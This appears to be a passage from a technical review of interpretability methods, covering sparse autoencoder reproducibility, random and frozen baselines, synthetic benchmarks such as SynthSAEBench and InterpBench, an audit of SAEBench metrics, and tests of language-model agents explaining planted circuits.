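Researchers choose the dictionary's size, so a feature that exists at only one size needs some explanation. Leask and colleagues compared two GPT-2 dictionaries, one with 1,536 latents and one with 768, and found that 657 latents (43%) in the larger one had no match in the smaller. The earlier post by Bussmann, Leask and colleagues puts the share at about 35%, but gives the same count of 657 for this pair.

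A low cosine alone doesn't prove that the smaller dictionary lacks anything, so a further test added latents from the larger SAE to the smaller one. A latent that carries new information should improve the reconstruction, while one that duplicates existing information should worsen it by counting the same thing twice. Most latents without a match improved it, and adding all 657 cut the smaller SAE's error by almost 10%. One of them was active on the phrase "make sure", and the most similar latents in the smaller dictionary had cosines of only about 0.3 with it.

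Leask and colleagues argue that bigger dictionaries are not necessarily better, and that even a very big one would not list all of the model's features. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can use six latents, one for each colour and each shape, and a blue square then activates two of them. A larger SAE has room for nine latents, one for each combination, and a blue square activates just one. Training penalises active latents, so it favours the nine combinations, even though the six simpler features describe the network better.

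"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" reports evidence that the latents of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can be split into smaller parts. The evidence comes from training a second SAE, called a "meta-SAE", on the decoder vectors of a GPT-2 SAE. The meta-SAE broke a latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people and Germany. Given descriptions of a latent's parts, another language model picked the correct latent out of five candidates 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts explained only about 55% of the variance in the decoder vectors, so the breakdown is far from complete. Still, these results make it hard to maintain that the latents of a large SAE are the model's basic units.

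A single refusal latent in a small dictionary might become several latents in a larger one, perhaps one for weapons and another for self-harm. Neither version is wrong, but a claim such as "the model has one refusal feature" would then depend on the dictionary size the researcher chose.

### Changing the data

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) show in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* that how much training data an SAE needs depends on what one wants from it. They trained SAEs on activations from 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and compared each with a reference trained on 500 million. By 25 to 50 million tokens, reconstruction and many benchmark scores were very close to the reference. Some scores did not improve with more data.

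The features themselves stabilized more slowly. In BatchTopK dictionaries with 16,384 latents on Gemma-2-2B, 2% of latents strictly matched the reference at 5 million tokens, 17% at 25 million and 29% at 50 million. (BatchTopK applies the TopK limit across a batch of tokens instead of to each token.) Weaker matches could pair unrelated features. In another set of SAEs on the same model, a latent for medical topics such as cancer was paired with one for mathematical expressions and code.

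Those percentages shouldn't be compared with 100%, since a new seed alone would prevent a perfect match. They may also be too high, because two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print have the same index number in both dictionaries. That would be very unlikely unless the runs started from the same random weights. Gemma Scope, a widely used public collection of SAEs, has the same problem. According to Paulo and Belrose, all its SAEs started from one seed, so agreement among its dictionaries is weaker evidence than it seems.

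| Study | SAEs compared | Latents with a match |
|---|---|---|
| Leask and colleagues | GPT-2, same size | 94% |
| Leask and colleagues | GPT-2, 1,536 latents against 768 | 57% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, 16,384 latents, new seed | 75% on average |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia 160M, 32,768 latents, new seed | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, 131,000 latents, new seed | 30% |
| Ghosh and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B, 50 million tokens against 500 million | 29% |

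The rows are not directly comparable because the models and designs differ, and because two of the papers (Paulo and Belrose; Ghosh and colleagues) require the encoder vectors to match as well as the decoder vectors. Even so, the results vary so much that finding a feature with an SAE is little evidence that somebody else would find it too.

Repeatability can also fail within a single SAE. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) checked whether a latent that is active on a text stays active when the text is paraphrased. In GPT-2, common latents nearly always did. Rare latents, which fire on 0.5% to 5% of inputs, stayed active 65% of the time in a small TopK dictionary and 58.5% of the time in a larger one that also allowed more active latents. Raising $k$, the number of active latents, from 32 to 128 lowered the rate for rare latents by about 15 percentage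 points, while the width of the dictionary hardly mattered. Many rare latents are barely in the top $k$, so a small change of wording can let another latent displace them. Some of these changes are correct, since a latent for a particular word should turn off when a paraphrase removes that word. But a latent for harmful requests, which could well be rare, should stay active when a request is reworded.

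### Sparse autoencoders on a network that has learned nothing

A feature that appears in every run can still be an artefact if the method produces the same artefact each time. A baseline can test for this by keeping everything about the method the same except the chance to learn the claimed feature.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the weights of Pythia models, the largest with 6.9 billion parameters, with random numbers of the same average and spread to remove what the models had learned. They then trained SAEs on these randomized models and scored the latents using automated interpretability, in which one language model call writes a description of what activates a latent and another uses the description to judge where the latent is active.

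In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, latents from the random networks scored about as well as latents from the trained one. The gap was larger in small models. To check the scoring, the researchers fed the trained model a new random vector for every token, even when a word repeated. Scores fell to nearly chance, so the test doesn't always give high scores.

The random networks did well because their input was still language. The word "with" always enters the network as the same vector, and the random weights always transform it in the same way, so a latent can respond reliably to "with". Describing the latent that way is accurate but doesn't reveal anything the model learned. Heap and colleagues found evidence for this when they measured how many different tokens activated each latent. In the trained model, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of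 more abstract features, while latents in the random models mostly responded to only one or a few.

Retraining with different seeds can reveal problems that description scores miss. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their seed test on a randomly initialised GPT-2, the share of stable latents fell sharply, even though the latents could still get high description scores. This result comes from one small model, but it is a good reason to run both kinds of test.

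### Known features that the SAE misses

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) first tested SAEs on artificial data in which they knew every feature. The features were 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, and each activation was the sum of about 20 of them, with varying strengths. They trained four kinds of SAE on this data: TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU (which learns a separate activation threshold for each latent) and Matryoshka (which nests smaller dictionaries inside larger ones). Every SAE had 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active at a time, to match the data. They counted a feature as recovered if some latent had a cosine above 0.8 with it.

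The usual measure of reconstruction is explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than always predicting the average. In the easier version of the test, where all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features, with BatchTopK finding 3 of the 3,200.

In the more realistic version, some features were thousands of times more common than others. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features. The other three recovered 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

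These two numbers are more compatible than they seem. With the frequencies Korznikov and colleagues chose, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature appearances. An SAE can rebuild a lot of the data from those alone and approximate the rest. The rarest features appear about three times in a million samples, so missing them barely worsens reconstruction. If refusal of some unusual kind of request is rare in the training text, an SAE could miss it and still have an excellent reconstruction score.

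TopK's success in the easy version doesn't fully carry over to real models. If real features were like those artificial ones, TopK SAEs trained with different seeds would nearly always learn the same features, but they don't.

### Freezing part of the autoencoder

For their second study, on real models, Korznikov and colleagues built SAEs that were partly prevented from learning. They used three baselines, each trained on the same activations as an ordinary SAE:

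- The frozen decoder keeps every latent's direction at its random starting value.
- The soft-frozen decoder lets each direction move, but only as long as its cosine with the starting value stays at 0.8 or above.
- The frozen encoder keeps the random vectors that determine when each latent is active, and learns only the thresholds and the decoder.

The main tests used Gemma-2-2B and dictionaries of 73,728 latents. They covered reconstruction, automated interpretability, sparse probing (how well the single best latent can classify a concept such as sentiment), and causal editing (whether changing latents can alter one fact about a subject without altering others, tested with RAVEL). The baselines came close to fully trained SAEs on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72), and did slightly better on causal editing (0.73 against 0.72).

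No single baseline achieved all three. These are the averages for BatchTopK SAEs in layer 12, with 160 active latents:

| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The probing figure in the headline comes from the frozen decoder and the editing figure from the soft-frozen one. Picking the best baseline separately for each test makes the baselines look stronger than any single one is. It is also too strong to say that the baselines "match" the fully trained SAE. Across 30 comparisons covering two SAE designs, two layers of Gemma and one of Llama 3 8B, the fully trained SAE was significantly better at reconstruction in all 30, at sparse probing in 21 and at causal editing in 20. The remaining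 gaps could easily be real but too small to detect with only three seeds per comparison.

Another weakness of the causal editing score is that it averages success at changing the target fact and success at preserving the others, so an edit that does nothing can score about 0.5. One frozen-decoder SAE on Llama explained none of the variance, and its probing accuracy was 0.50, the same as guessing. Its editing score was still 0.485, against 0.527 for the fully trained SAE. On Llama, the closeness of the scores mostly shows that the test can't tell good dictionaries from useless ones.

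### How much can a soft-frozen decoder learn?

The soft-frozen decoder has the most impressive results but is the least convincing baseline. Korznikov and colleagues argue that it can't have learned the true features, because in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, the chance that a given direction lies within cosine 0.8 of any of 73,728 random starting vectors is less than 1 in $10^{315}$. The calculation is correct, but it only rules out a latent that points exactly along the feature, and a latent can still have a large component in that direction.

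A unit vector $d$ at the edge of the permitted range has the form

$$d = 0.8\,w + 0.6\,u,$$

where $w$ is the random start and $u$ is any unit vector perpendicular to it. Training chooses $u$. If it chooses a feature of the model, the latent ends up with a cosine of 0.6 with that feature. Two random vectors in this space typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so this is some thirty times more than chance. The SAE can do better still by starting from whichever of its 73,728 vectors happens to lie closest to the feature, which gets the cosine to about 0.68.

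Several latents can also work together. If four of them lean towards the same feature and are equally active, their random parts point in different directions and partly cancel out, while their learned parts add up. The cosine between their sum and the feature is

$$\frac{4 \times 0.6}{\sqrt{4 \times 0.8^2 + (4 \times 0.6)^2}} \approx 0.83.$$

The objection is sound in principle. Korznikov and colleagues provide most of the evidence needed to tell whether it explains the scores, because they also tried stricter limits. The last row below shows their fully frozen decoder with the same kind of random start.

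| Minimum cosine with the start | Length free to learn | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| 1 (frozen) | 0 | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |

The objection holds for causal editing. The score drops only a little as the limit on decoder movement tightens to 0.95, then falls sharply when the decoder is fully frozen. A small amount of learning therefore accounted for much of the score, so the 0.73 doesn't show that random directions are as good as learned ones.

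The sparse probing score, by contrast, is about the same whether or not the decoder can change, so learning in the decoder can't explain it. But the encoder was free to learn in every row of this table, and it determines when latents are active, which is all that sparse probing and automated interpretability examine. The proper baseline for both tests is therefore the frozen encoder. It scored 0.64 on probing, which retains about 60% of the fully trained SAE's advantage over guessing, and roughly 30% of its latents scored above 0.7 on interpretability. These results are lower than the headline figures but still uncomfortably high for latents whose activity depends on random vectors. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that the frozen encoder does well on probing because, with tens of thousands of latents to choose from, some will line up with almost any concept by chance.

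### What the baselines refute

These experiments refute the once-common inference that an SAE with good scores has found the model's features. An SAE can reconstruct activations well while missing more than 90% of the features. Its latents can receive good descriptions even when the underlying network has learned nothing, and a random encoder achieves much of a good probing score.

These results don't show that any particular latent is spurious. The scores are averages over many latents, and two dictionaries can have similar averages even if only one contains a real refusal feature. Heap and colleagues state that they are not claiming SAEs learn nothing extra from trained models, and Korznikov and colleagues say their work is a criticism of evaluation methods, not a verdict on SAEs.

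A claim about one latent needs its own baseline, found through the same kind of search. Suppose a researcher searches 73,728 latents for the one whose removal most reduces refusals, and removing it reduces them by 60 percentage points. That result should be compared with the best of 73,728 latents in a frozen SAE, chosen in the same way and tested on the same fresh prompts. If removing the frozen SAE's latent reduces refusals by 55 points, the trained SAE has added very little. If the reduction is only 5 points, the original latent has passed a serious test, and the next step is to retrain the SAE with new seeds and check whether the latent reappears.

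The same two tests apply to the refusal direction $\hat r$, which is computed without an SAE. The researcher can split the 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts into halves, compute a direction from each half, and check that the two directions are nearly the same. For the baseline, the researcher can shuffle the labels at random and recompute the direction many times. Some shuffled directions will separate their own prompts fairly well, because 256 prompts are few compared with the thousands of dimensions available. On new prompts, $\hat r$ should still do better than chance, while the shuffled directions should not.

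## Testing methods and scores where the right answer is known

Retraining an SAE or comparing it with a weakened copy can expose a bad feature, but neither test can confirm that a feature is good unless the right answer is known. Researchers therefore also test their methods on artificial systems whose features or circuits they chose. (A circuit is a subset of a network's components that someone claims carries out a behaviour.) They can use the same systems to check the benchmark scores that people compare SAEs with.

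### Activations mixed from a known dictionary

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, generate artificial 768-dimensional activations from a dictionary of 16,384 features. Each feature is a random direction, which they adjust slightly to reduce overlap with the others. Some overlap is unavoidable because there are about 21 times as many features as dimensions. The cosine similarity between a feature and its closest neighbour averages about 0.15.

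The first step in making an activation is to choose which features are active. Each feature gets a random number from a standard normal distribution (a bell curve) and is active if that number exceeds a threshold. A feature meant to be active 10% of the time has a threshold of 1.28, because 10% of draws exceed 1.28. The draws are correlated, so some features tend to appear together. The most common features are active about 40% of the time and the rarest about 0.05%. On average, 34 features are active at once.

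Most of the features also belong to one of 128 trees. Each tree has one root, 4 children, 16 grandchildren and 64 great-grandchildren, so the trees contain 10,880 features in total. A child can be active only if its parent is, and only one sibling can be active at a time. For example, a "dog" feature would require "animal" and rule out "bird". A child's strength also scales with its parent's. If "animal" has an average strength of 5 but appears at 4, a "dog" strength drawn at 4.5 shrinks to $4.5 \times 4/5 = 3.6$.

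The activation is the sum of the active features' directions $d_i$, weighted by their strengths $c_i$, plus a constant vector:

$$a = \sum_i c_i d_i + b.$$

The SAE receives only $a$, but the researchers know every $c_i$ and $d_i$, so they can grade it exactly. One grade, the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), pairs latents with features one to one and averages the cosines of the pairs. The other, F1, treats each latent as a detector for the feature it most resembles:

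$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}.$$

Here $P$ is the share of the latent's activations that occur when the feature is present, and $R$ is the share of the feature's appearances in which the latent activates.

The best of the five SAE designs, Matryoshka, reached a peak F1 of about 0.88. Ordinary probes trained with labels on the same activations averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features, so the activations contained information that the SAEs failed to isolate.

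The test also showed that one design, the Matching Pursuit SAE, reconstructed well for the wrong reason. This SAE picks latents one at a time and subtracts each one's contribution before picking the next. It had the best reconstruction but poor features. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso fit the dictionary into fewer dimensions, the SAE's reconstruction improved while its MCC and F1 fell. They conclude that its reconstruction relied on accidental overlaps between directions. Nobody could have established this on a real model, because the overlaps there are unknown.

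### The six metrics in Chanin's audit

Since nobody can compute MCC or F1 for a real language model, researchers rely on substitute scores. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) proposed the standard collection, *SAEBench*, which has eight metrics. They applied it to more than 200 SAEs and warned that some of the metrics were noisy.

In May 2026, Chanin, a co-author of both benchmarks, published an audit of six SAEBench metrics, one of them a later addition. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) covers the metrics meant to measure an SAE's overall quality:

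| Metric | What the test does |
|---|---|
| Sparse probing | Picks the $k$ latents that best separate two classes of text, such as French and not French, and trains a probe on those latents alone; uses 5 datasets |
| sae-probes | Runs the same kind of test on 113 datasets and tunes the probe's settings by cross-validation |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Trains a probe for profession on biased data, for example with only male doctors, then ablates the $N$ latents most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears |
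| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Trains a probe for each of several professions, ablates the $N$ latents that matter most to one probe, and measures how much more that probe suffers than the others |
| Automated interpretability | Checks how well a language model's description of a latent predicts which texts activate it |
| RAVEL | Checks whether changing latents can alter one fact alone; this is the causal editing test that Korznikov and colleagues used |

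In Karvonen and colleagues' example of RAVEL, the experimenter copies some latent values from the word "Tokyo" to the word "Paris". The model should then place Paris in Japan but still report that Parisians speak French. The disentanglement score is the average of a cause score, which measures whether the intended fact changed, and an isolation score, which measures whether the other facts stayed the same.

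### How large a difference has to be

Chanin first measured how much noise each score contains. He ran every metric five times on a public Gemma-2-2B SAE with about 65,000 latents, changing only the random seed of the evaluation.

Suppose a researcher evaluates two SAEs once each. If one score has standard deviation $s$, the difference between two independent scores has standard deviation $\sqrt 2\, s$. With a known $s$, a difference would be significant at the 5% level if it exceeded 1.96 times that amount. Five runs give only a rough estimate of $s$, so Chanin replaces 1.96 with 2.776, the corresponding value of the t-distribution with four degrees of freedom:

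$$|\Delta|^* = 2.776 \times \sqrt 2 \times s \approx 3.93\,s.$$

For SCR with 500 latents ablated, $s$ is 0.022, so the minimum reliable difference is $3.93 \times 0.022 \approx 0.086$. If one SAE scores 0.35, another would need to score about 0.44 before a researcher could call it better.

| Metric | Average score | Standard deviation | Minimum reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAVEL disentanglement | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
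| sae-probes, $k = 5$ | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, $k = 1$ | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| SCR, $N = 10$ | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| SCR, $N = 500$ | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
| TPP, $N = 50$ | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

TPP with 50 latents is the worst case in the table, with a minimum reliable difference nearly as large as the score itself. Sparse probing with one latent is also too noisy for a single pair of evaluations to establish the gap of 0.03 that Korznikov and colleagues found, over three seeds, between trained SAEs and those with a frozen decoder.

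RAVEL's disentanglement score, the average of its cause and isolation scores, had a standard deviation of 0.001 across runs. The cause and isolation scores themselves had standard deviations of 0.019 and 0.018. If they varied independently, their average would have a standard deviation of about 0.013. They must therefore move in opposite directions, so a run with a more effective edit also does more damage to other facts.

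These thresholds account only for noise in the evaluation. Someone who claims that one SAE *design* is better than another must also show that the difference persists when the SAEs are retrained.

### Telling autoencoders apart

Chanin next checked whether the metrics can distinguish SAEs that really differ. He trained two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka SAEs on Gemma-2-2B for 1.5 billion tokens each and scored them at regular checkpoints. For each metric, he divided the spread in scores between the four SAEs by the typical variation between checkpoints of one SAE. The ratio was 14.2 for reconstruction error, 5.4 to 6.6 for sae-probes, depending on $k$, 2.8 to 4.2 for ordinary sparse probing, and 1.8 for automated interpretability.

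A harder test used four Matryoshka SAEs that differed in a single training setting, each trained from three seeds. Only 7 of 34 scores showed differences between the variants that clearly exceeded the noise: four basic measures such as reconstruction error, sae-probes with one or five latents, and RAVEL disentanglement. The average rank correlation between metrics also fell from 0.44 on the four very different SAEs to 0.08 on the four similar ones. Most published improvements to SAEs are small changes of this kind, so a ranking based on one run per design may be largely due to luck.

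A further problem with SCR and TPP is that both scores fell during training in all four of the long runs when 50 or more latents were ablated. SCR also fell at its standard setting of 10 latents in both BatchTopK SAEs. In a separate test in the same audit, an SAE with random weights scored close to zero on both metrics at the standard setting. At least at that setting, Chanin therefore goes too far in saying that the falling scores lead to the absurd conclusion that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one.

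A falling score could be accurate, because training rewards good reconstruction with few active latents, and features could get worse while reconstruction improves. Similarly, Karvonen and colleagues found that in most SAE designs, larger dictionaries reconstructed activations better but separated concepts less cleanly. Determining whether the problem is in the metric or the SAE requires knowing the true features.

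### Comparing the scores with known truth

For this test, Chanin trained 35 SAEs on SynthSAEBench (five designs at seven levels of sparsity) and wrote artificial versions of three metrics. The sparse probing task, for example, is to predict whether feature 1,347 is active, rather than whether a text is French. He could not include automated interpretability or RAVEL because they need real language.

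He then ranked the SAEs by each metric and compared each ranking with the ranking by MCC. A rank correlation of 1 means the two orders are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. The columns show results for increasing numbers of latents (1, 4 and 16 for sparse probing; 10, 100 and 500 for the other two).

| Metric | Fewest latents | Middle | Most latents |
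|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single features | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Sparse probing, combinations of features | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| TPP | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| TPP, features too rare for the SAE to learn | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| SCR | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

Sparse probing did best. Its main weakness is that its scores cluster near the maximum. With 16 latents, nearly every trained SAE scored above 0.99 on single features, although their MCC values ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

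At its standard setting of 10 latents, TPP's score was unrelated to MCC. At every setting, it tracked MCC better on features that the SAEs were too small to learn, which were meant as a negative control, than on learnable ones. Chanin suspects that TPP responds to how the SAE mixes features together. He also compared the metrics with F1, and the TPP scores for learnable features correlated negatively with it at all three settings.

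SCR seems to work fairly well with 10 latents but does badly with 500. One likely reason is that a perfect SAE has exactly one latent for an unwanted feature, so ablating 500 latents deletes 499 others, some of which the probe may need. An SAE that spreads the feature over many latents could lose less of what the probe needs. Even with 10 latents, SCR ranked an artificial SAE with perfect features below 11 of the 35 trained ones. On three altered versions of the synthetic data, its correlation with MCC ranged from −0.10 to 0.90, though each correlation comes from only five SAEs and one seed.

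Chanin recommends abandoning both SCR and TPP and considers sae-probes the most reliable metric tested. The evidence is strong against TPP and against SCR with many latents. It is weaker against SCR with 10 latents, but still a good enough reason not to rely on it. The endorsement of sae-probes is based on its low noise and its ability to distinguish between SAEs, because the known-truth test used a simpler form of sparse probing.

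Even a high sae-probes score provides no evidence that a latent's decoder vector is right. In another test, Chanin shuffled the decoder vectors of a real SAE, so that each latent was active at the right times but pointed in the wrong direction. The sae-probes score stayed at 0.881, and the scores for sparse probing and automated interpretability barely changed, while RAVEL disentanglement fell from 0.697 to 0.290. This matters for claims of reliance because a researcher who ablates a "refusal latent" removes its decoder vector.

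### Transformers compiled from a program

Synthetic activations can't test a claim about what a model relies on, because no network uses the features they contain. Such a test requires a working network with a known mechanism. *Tracr* (2023), a compiler by Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, builds one by turning a short program into the weights of a transformer.

The programs are in RASP, a small language whose operations resemble those of a transformer. This one computes, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x":

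```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

For the input x, a, c, x, the variable `is_x` is 1, 0, 0, 1. Averaging it over all positions up to the current one gives 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. Tracr builds the corresponding transformer in six steps:

1. It represents the program as a graph, with one node per operation.
2. It works out which values each variable can take.
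3. It translates operations on single positions into multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), and operations that move information between positions into attention heads.
4. It assigns these components to layers, so that each one runs after the components it depends on.
5. It gives each variable its own directions in the residual stream, perpendicular to all the others.
6. It writes out the weight matrices.

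The resulting model has a 14-dimensional residual stream. One dimension holds `is_x`, one holds `frac_prevs`, and the other 12 hold the input. An MLP in the first layer computes `is_x`, and an attention head in the second layer averages it. The remaining components do nothing, so including any of them in the circuit is an error.

Compiled models are unusually easy to read because their weights are mostly zeros and each variable has its own set of dimensions. In *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers* (Thurnherr and Riesen, 2024), a second network learned to recover programs from compiled weights. It reproduced more than 30% of the test programs exactly, and more than 70% of its outputs were functionally equivalent to the original programs. No comparable decompiler exists for ordinary language models, which lack both properties.

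Lindner and colleagues tried to make their models more realistic by training compressed versions with fewer dimensions. The model above still worked well with 6 dimensions instead of 14. A compressed model that sorts numbers kept nearly perfect accuracy, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the original's. It had apparently stored each number's target position as a single quantity instead of using a separate dimension for each position. It gave the right answers by a slightly different method, so the program no longer described it exactly.

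### Transformers trained to follow a program

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *INTERPBENCH*, handle this problem by making agreement with the program part of the training. They start with a fresh transformer, assign each of the program's variables to a component, and leave other components unassigned. Training then penalizes three kinds of error:

- **Wrong answers.** The transformer's output on an ordinary input differs from the program's.
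- **Wrong response to a patch.** The researchers patch an assigned component with its activation from another input and swap the matching variable in the program. The two outputs should agree.
- **Leaks.** They patch an unassigned component in the same way, and the output should not change.

If the researchers use the input x, a, c, x again and patch in `is_x` from the input a, x, a, a, the variable becomes 0, 1, 0, 0. Both the program and the transformer should then output 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4. If the researchers patch an unassigned attention head instead, the output should stay at 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2.

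The new part of the training method is a penalty for leaks, which occur when unassigned components affect the answer. Without the penalty, the transformers leaked even though they passed every patching test on the assigned components. Gupta and colleagues used the penalty to train their 16 main models until the models passed 100% of both kinds of patching test on held-out inputs.

Gupta and colleagues accept that the planted circuits may not be entirely true. When they replaced activations with zeros instead of activations from another input, some unassigned components affected the output. Training allows this because a component can contribute the same constant on every input and still pass the test for leaks. However, the researchers also note that many others in the field consider zeroing unreliable.

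InterpBench contains 85 models based on Tracr programs and one based on indirect-object identification, the task of completing a sentence such as "When Ann and Ben left, Ben gave the keys to" with "Ann". The circuit planted in that last model is a simplified version of one that other researchers found in GPT-2. It detects the repeated name, suppresses it and outputs the other name.

Gupta and colleagues used the 16 main models to compare automatic methods for finding circuits. ACDC, which tests connections by intervening on them, clearly beat Subnetwork Probing, which uses gradients to learn which components to keep (p ≈ 0.0004). An earlier comparison on a few tasks had found no significant difference between them. ACDC did not differ significantly from a third method, edge attribution patching with integrated gradients. A non-significant difference on 16 models doesn't establish that these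 two methods are equally good, although Gupta and colleagues describe them that way.

### Can language models explain known circuits?

After finding a circuit's components, researchers still have to explain what each one does. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (June 2026), Khan, Kohli and colleagues tested whether language-model agents can do this. Their benchmark, AgenticInterpBench, uses 84 InterpBench circuits with 163 components. They left out indirect-object identification because an agent might remember the published answer.

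For each component, the agent inspects the activations, proposes a role, designs an intervention to test the proposal, and runs the code. If the test refutes the proposal, the agent tries again, up to three times. It then chooses one of five labels, such as "indicator" for a component that detects a condition, and writes a description. Finally, it has to work out what the whole circuit does. Two language models grade the written answers, and the lower grade counts.

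| Agent's model | Correct label | Description quality (0 to 1) | Correct task | Code ran without error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% |

The label scores are less impressive than they look, because an agent that always answered "mapper", the most common label, would be right 44% of the time. The descriptions are a harder test, and even the best agents got little more than half the credit.

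In a sample of 17 components, human raters found that nearly all the explanations proposed by the three stronger models fitted what the agents had observed. The models had more trouble testing these explanations. GPT-5.4 designed the best experiments, but almost half of its code failed to run, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote reliable code for weaker experiments. Newer models may have fewer of these problems.

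Khan and colleagues also gave 31 of the circuits to Claude Code, a general coding agent, which ran the same Claude model as their own agent but without the prescribed steps. It identified the task as often as their agent did, but it performed an intervention in only 15 cases. In four cases, it guessed the task from the example inputs and outputs without loading the network. A correct account of what a circuit does is therefore poor evidence that the agent has understood how it works.

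### Are planted answers too simple?

Results from all these tests may not carry over to real models, which are messier. Each InterpBench model carries out one small algorithm, whereas a language model does many things at once. Gupta and colleagues show that InterpBench models' weights look more like those of ordinarily trained transformers than Tracr's do, and that ACDC's behavior on them is also closer to its behavior on ordinarily trained transformers. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026), which draws on both collections, describes the InterpBench models only as "claimed to be more realistic".

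A more basic limitation of SynthSAEBench is that it builds every activation from linear directions, the structure SAEs are designed to find. An SAE could recover all 16,384 features and still be unsuitable for a model that stores some concepts along curves. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge this, and add that nobody knows how many features a real model has or how strongly those features are correlated, so the benchmark's settings for both are guesses.

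SynthSAEBench argues that failure in an easy case is still informative. Its features are linear, and SAEs still fall short. Non-linear features therefore can't be the whole explanation for SAEs' poor results on language models, as people often suggest. Lindner and colleagues similarly treat compiled models as a minimum test that a method should pass before anyone trusts it on a real network.

This reply is right if the artificial case is easier in every way that matters to the method, but sometimes it isn't. Gupta and colleagues found that their training procedure left the models with very small gradients, which may explain why some gradient-based methods did badly. Those methods could do better on an ordinary model. SynthSAEBench estimates that its features are packed about as tightly as a billion features would be in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B. If real models have far fewer, the synthetic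 test is harder than reality in that respect. How well a design does can also depend on the test's settings. Matryoshka SAEs had the best features in SynthSAEBench but recovered fewer than 10% of the features in Korznikov and colleagues' synthetic test, although the two studies used different measures.

SynthSAEBench reproduces patterns seen in real models, which is the best evidence that it is realistic enough to be useful. For example, in both the benchmark and real models, Matryoshka SAEs do well on concepts despite mediocre reconstruction, and supervised probes beat SAEs. These similarities support using the benchmark to compare SAE designs, but they are much weaker evidence that real features resemble the synthetic ones. Researchers can create a more realistic test by planting a hidden behaviour in a full-sized language model, but then they know what the model does without knowing which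 features it uses.

Khan and colleagues directly compared planted and natural circuits, which is rare. For the natural case, they gave three of their agents a ten-component circuit that Llama-3-8B uses to add three numbers, then checked the agents' descriptions against component roles the researchers had worked out by intervention. Claude Sonnet 4.6 described eight components correctly and GPT-5.4 six. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had the best descriptions on the planted circuits, got one right and seven wrong, often because it treated as a cause a signal that only correlated with the answer. One circuit is too few to rank the models, but the result shows that a good score on planted circuits does not guarantee good explanations of natural ones.

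## Testing reliance by changing the feature

Gemini 3.1 Pro's mistake on the addition circuit, treating a correlated signal as a cause, is an old one in interpretability. Barez and colleagues date the heyday of probing to 2016–2019, when researchers catalogued many properties they could decode from activations. Critics then questioned how to interpret a good probe score, and their debate produced two controls. A control task trains the same kind of probe on meaningless labels, such as a random category for each word. If the probe learns those nearly as well, its score on the real labels may reflect its own capacity to memorise. In amnesic probing, researchers remove the property from the activations and check whether the model's predictions change, which tests whether the model uses the property rather than only whether a probe can decode it.

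In all of today's tests of causal relevance, the experimenter changes something inside the network, lets the remaining layers run, and measures the output. The tests differ in what replaces the original signal.

### Zero, mean and resample ablation

Ablating a component means replacing its output with another value, because the next layer still needs an input. Zero ablation replaces the output with zeros, mean ablation with the component's average output over a dataset, and resample ablation with its output on another, randomly chosen prompt. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), which introduced the circuit-finding method ACDC, notes that different projects had used different replacements.

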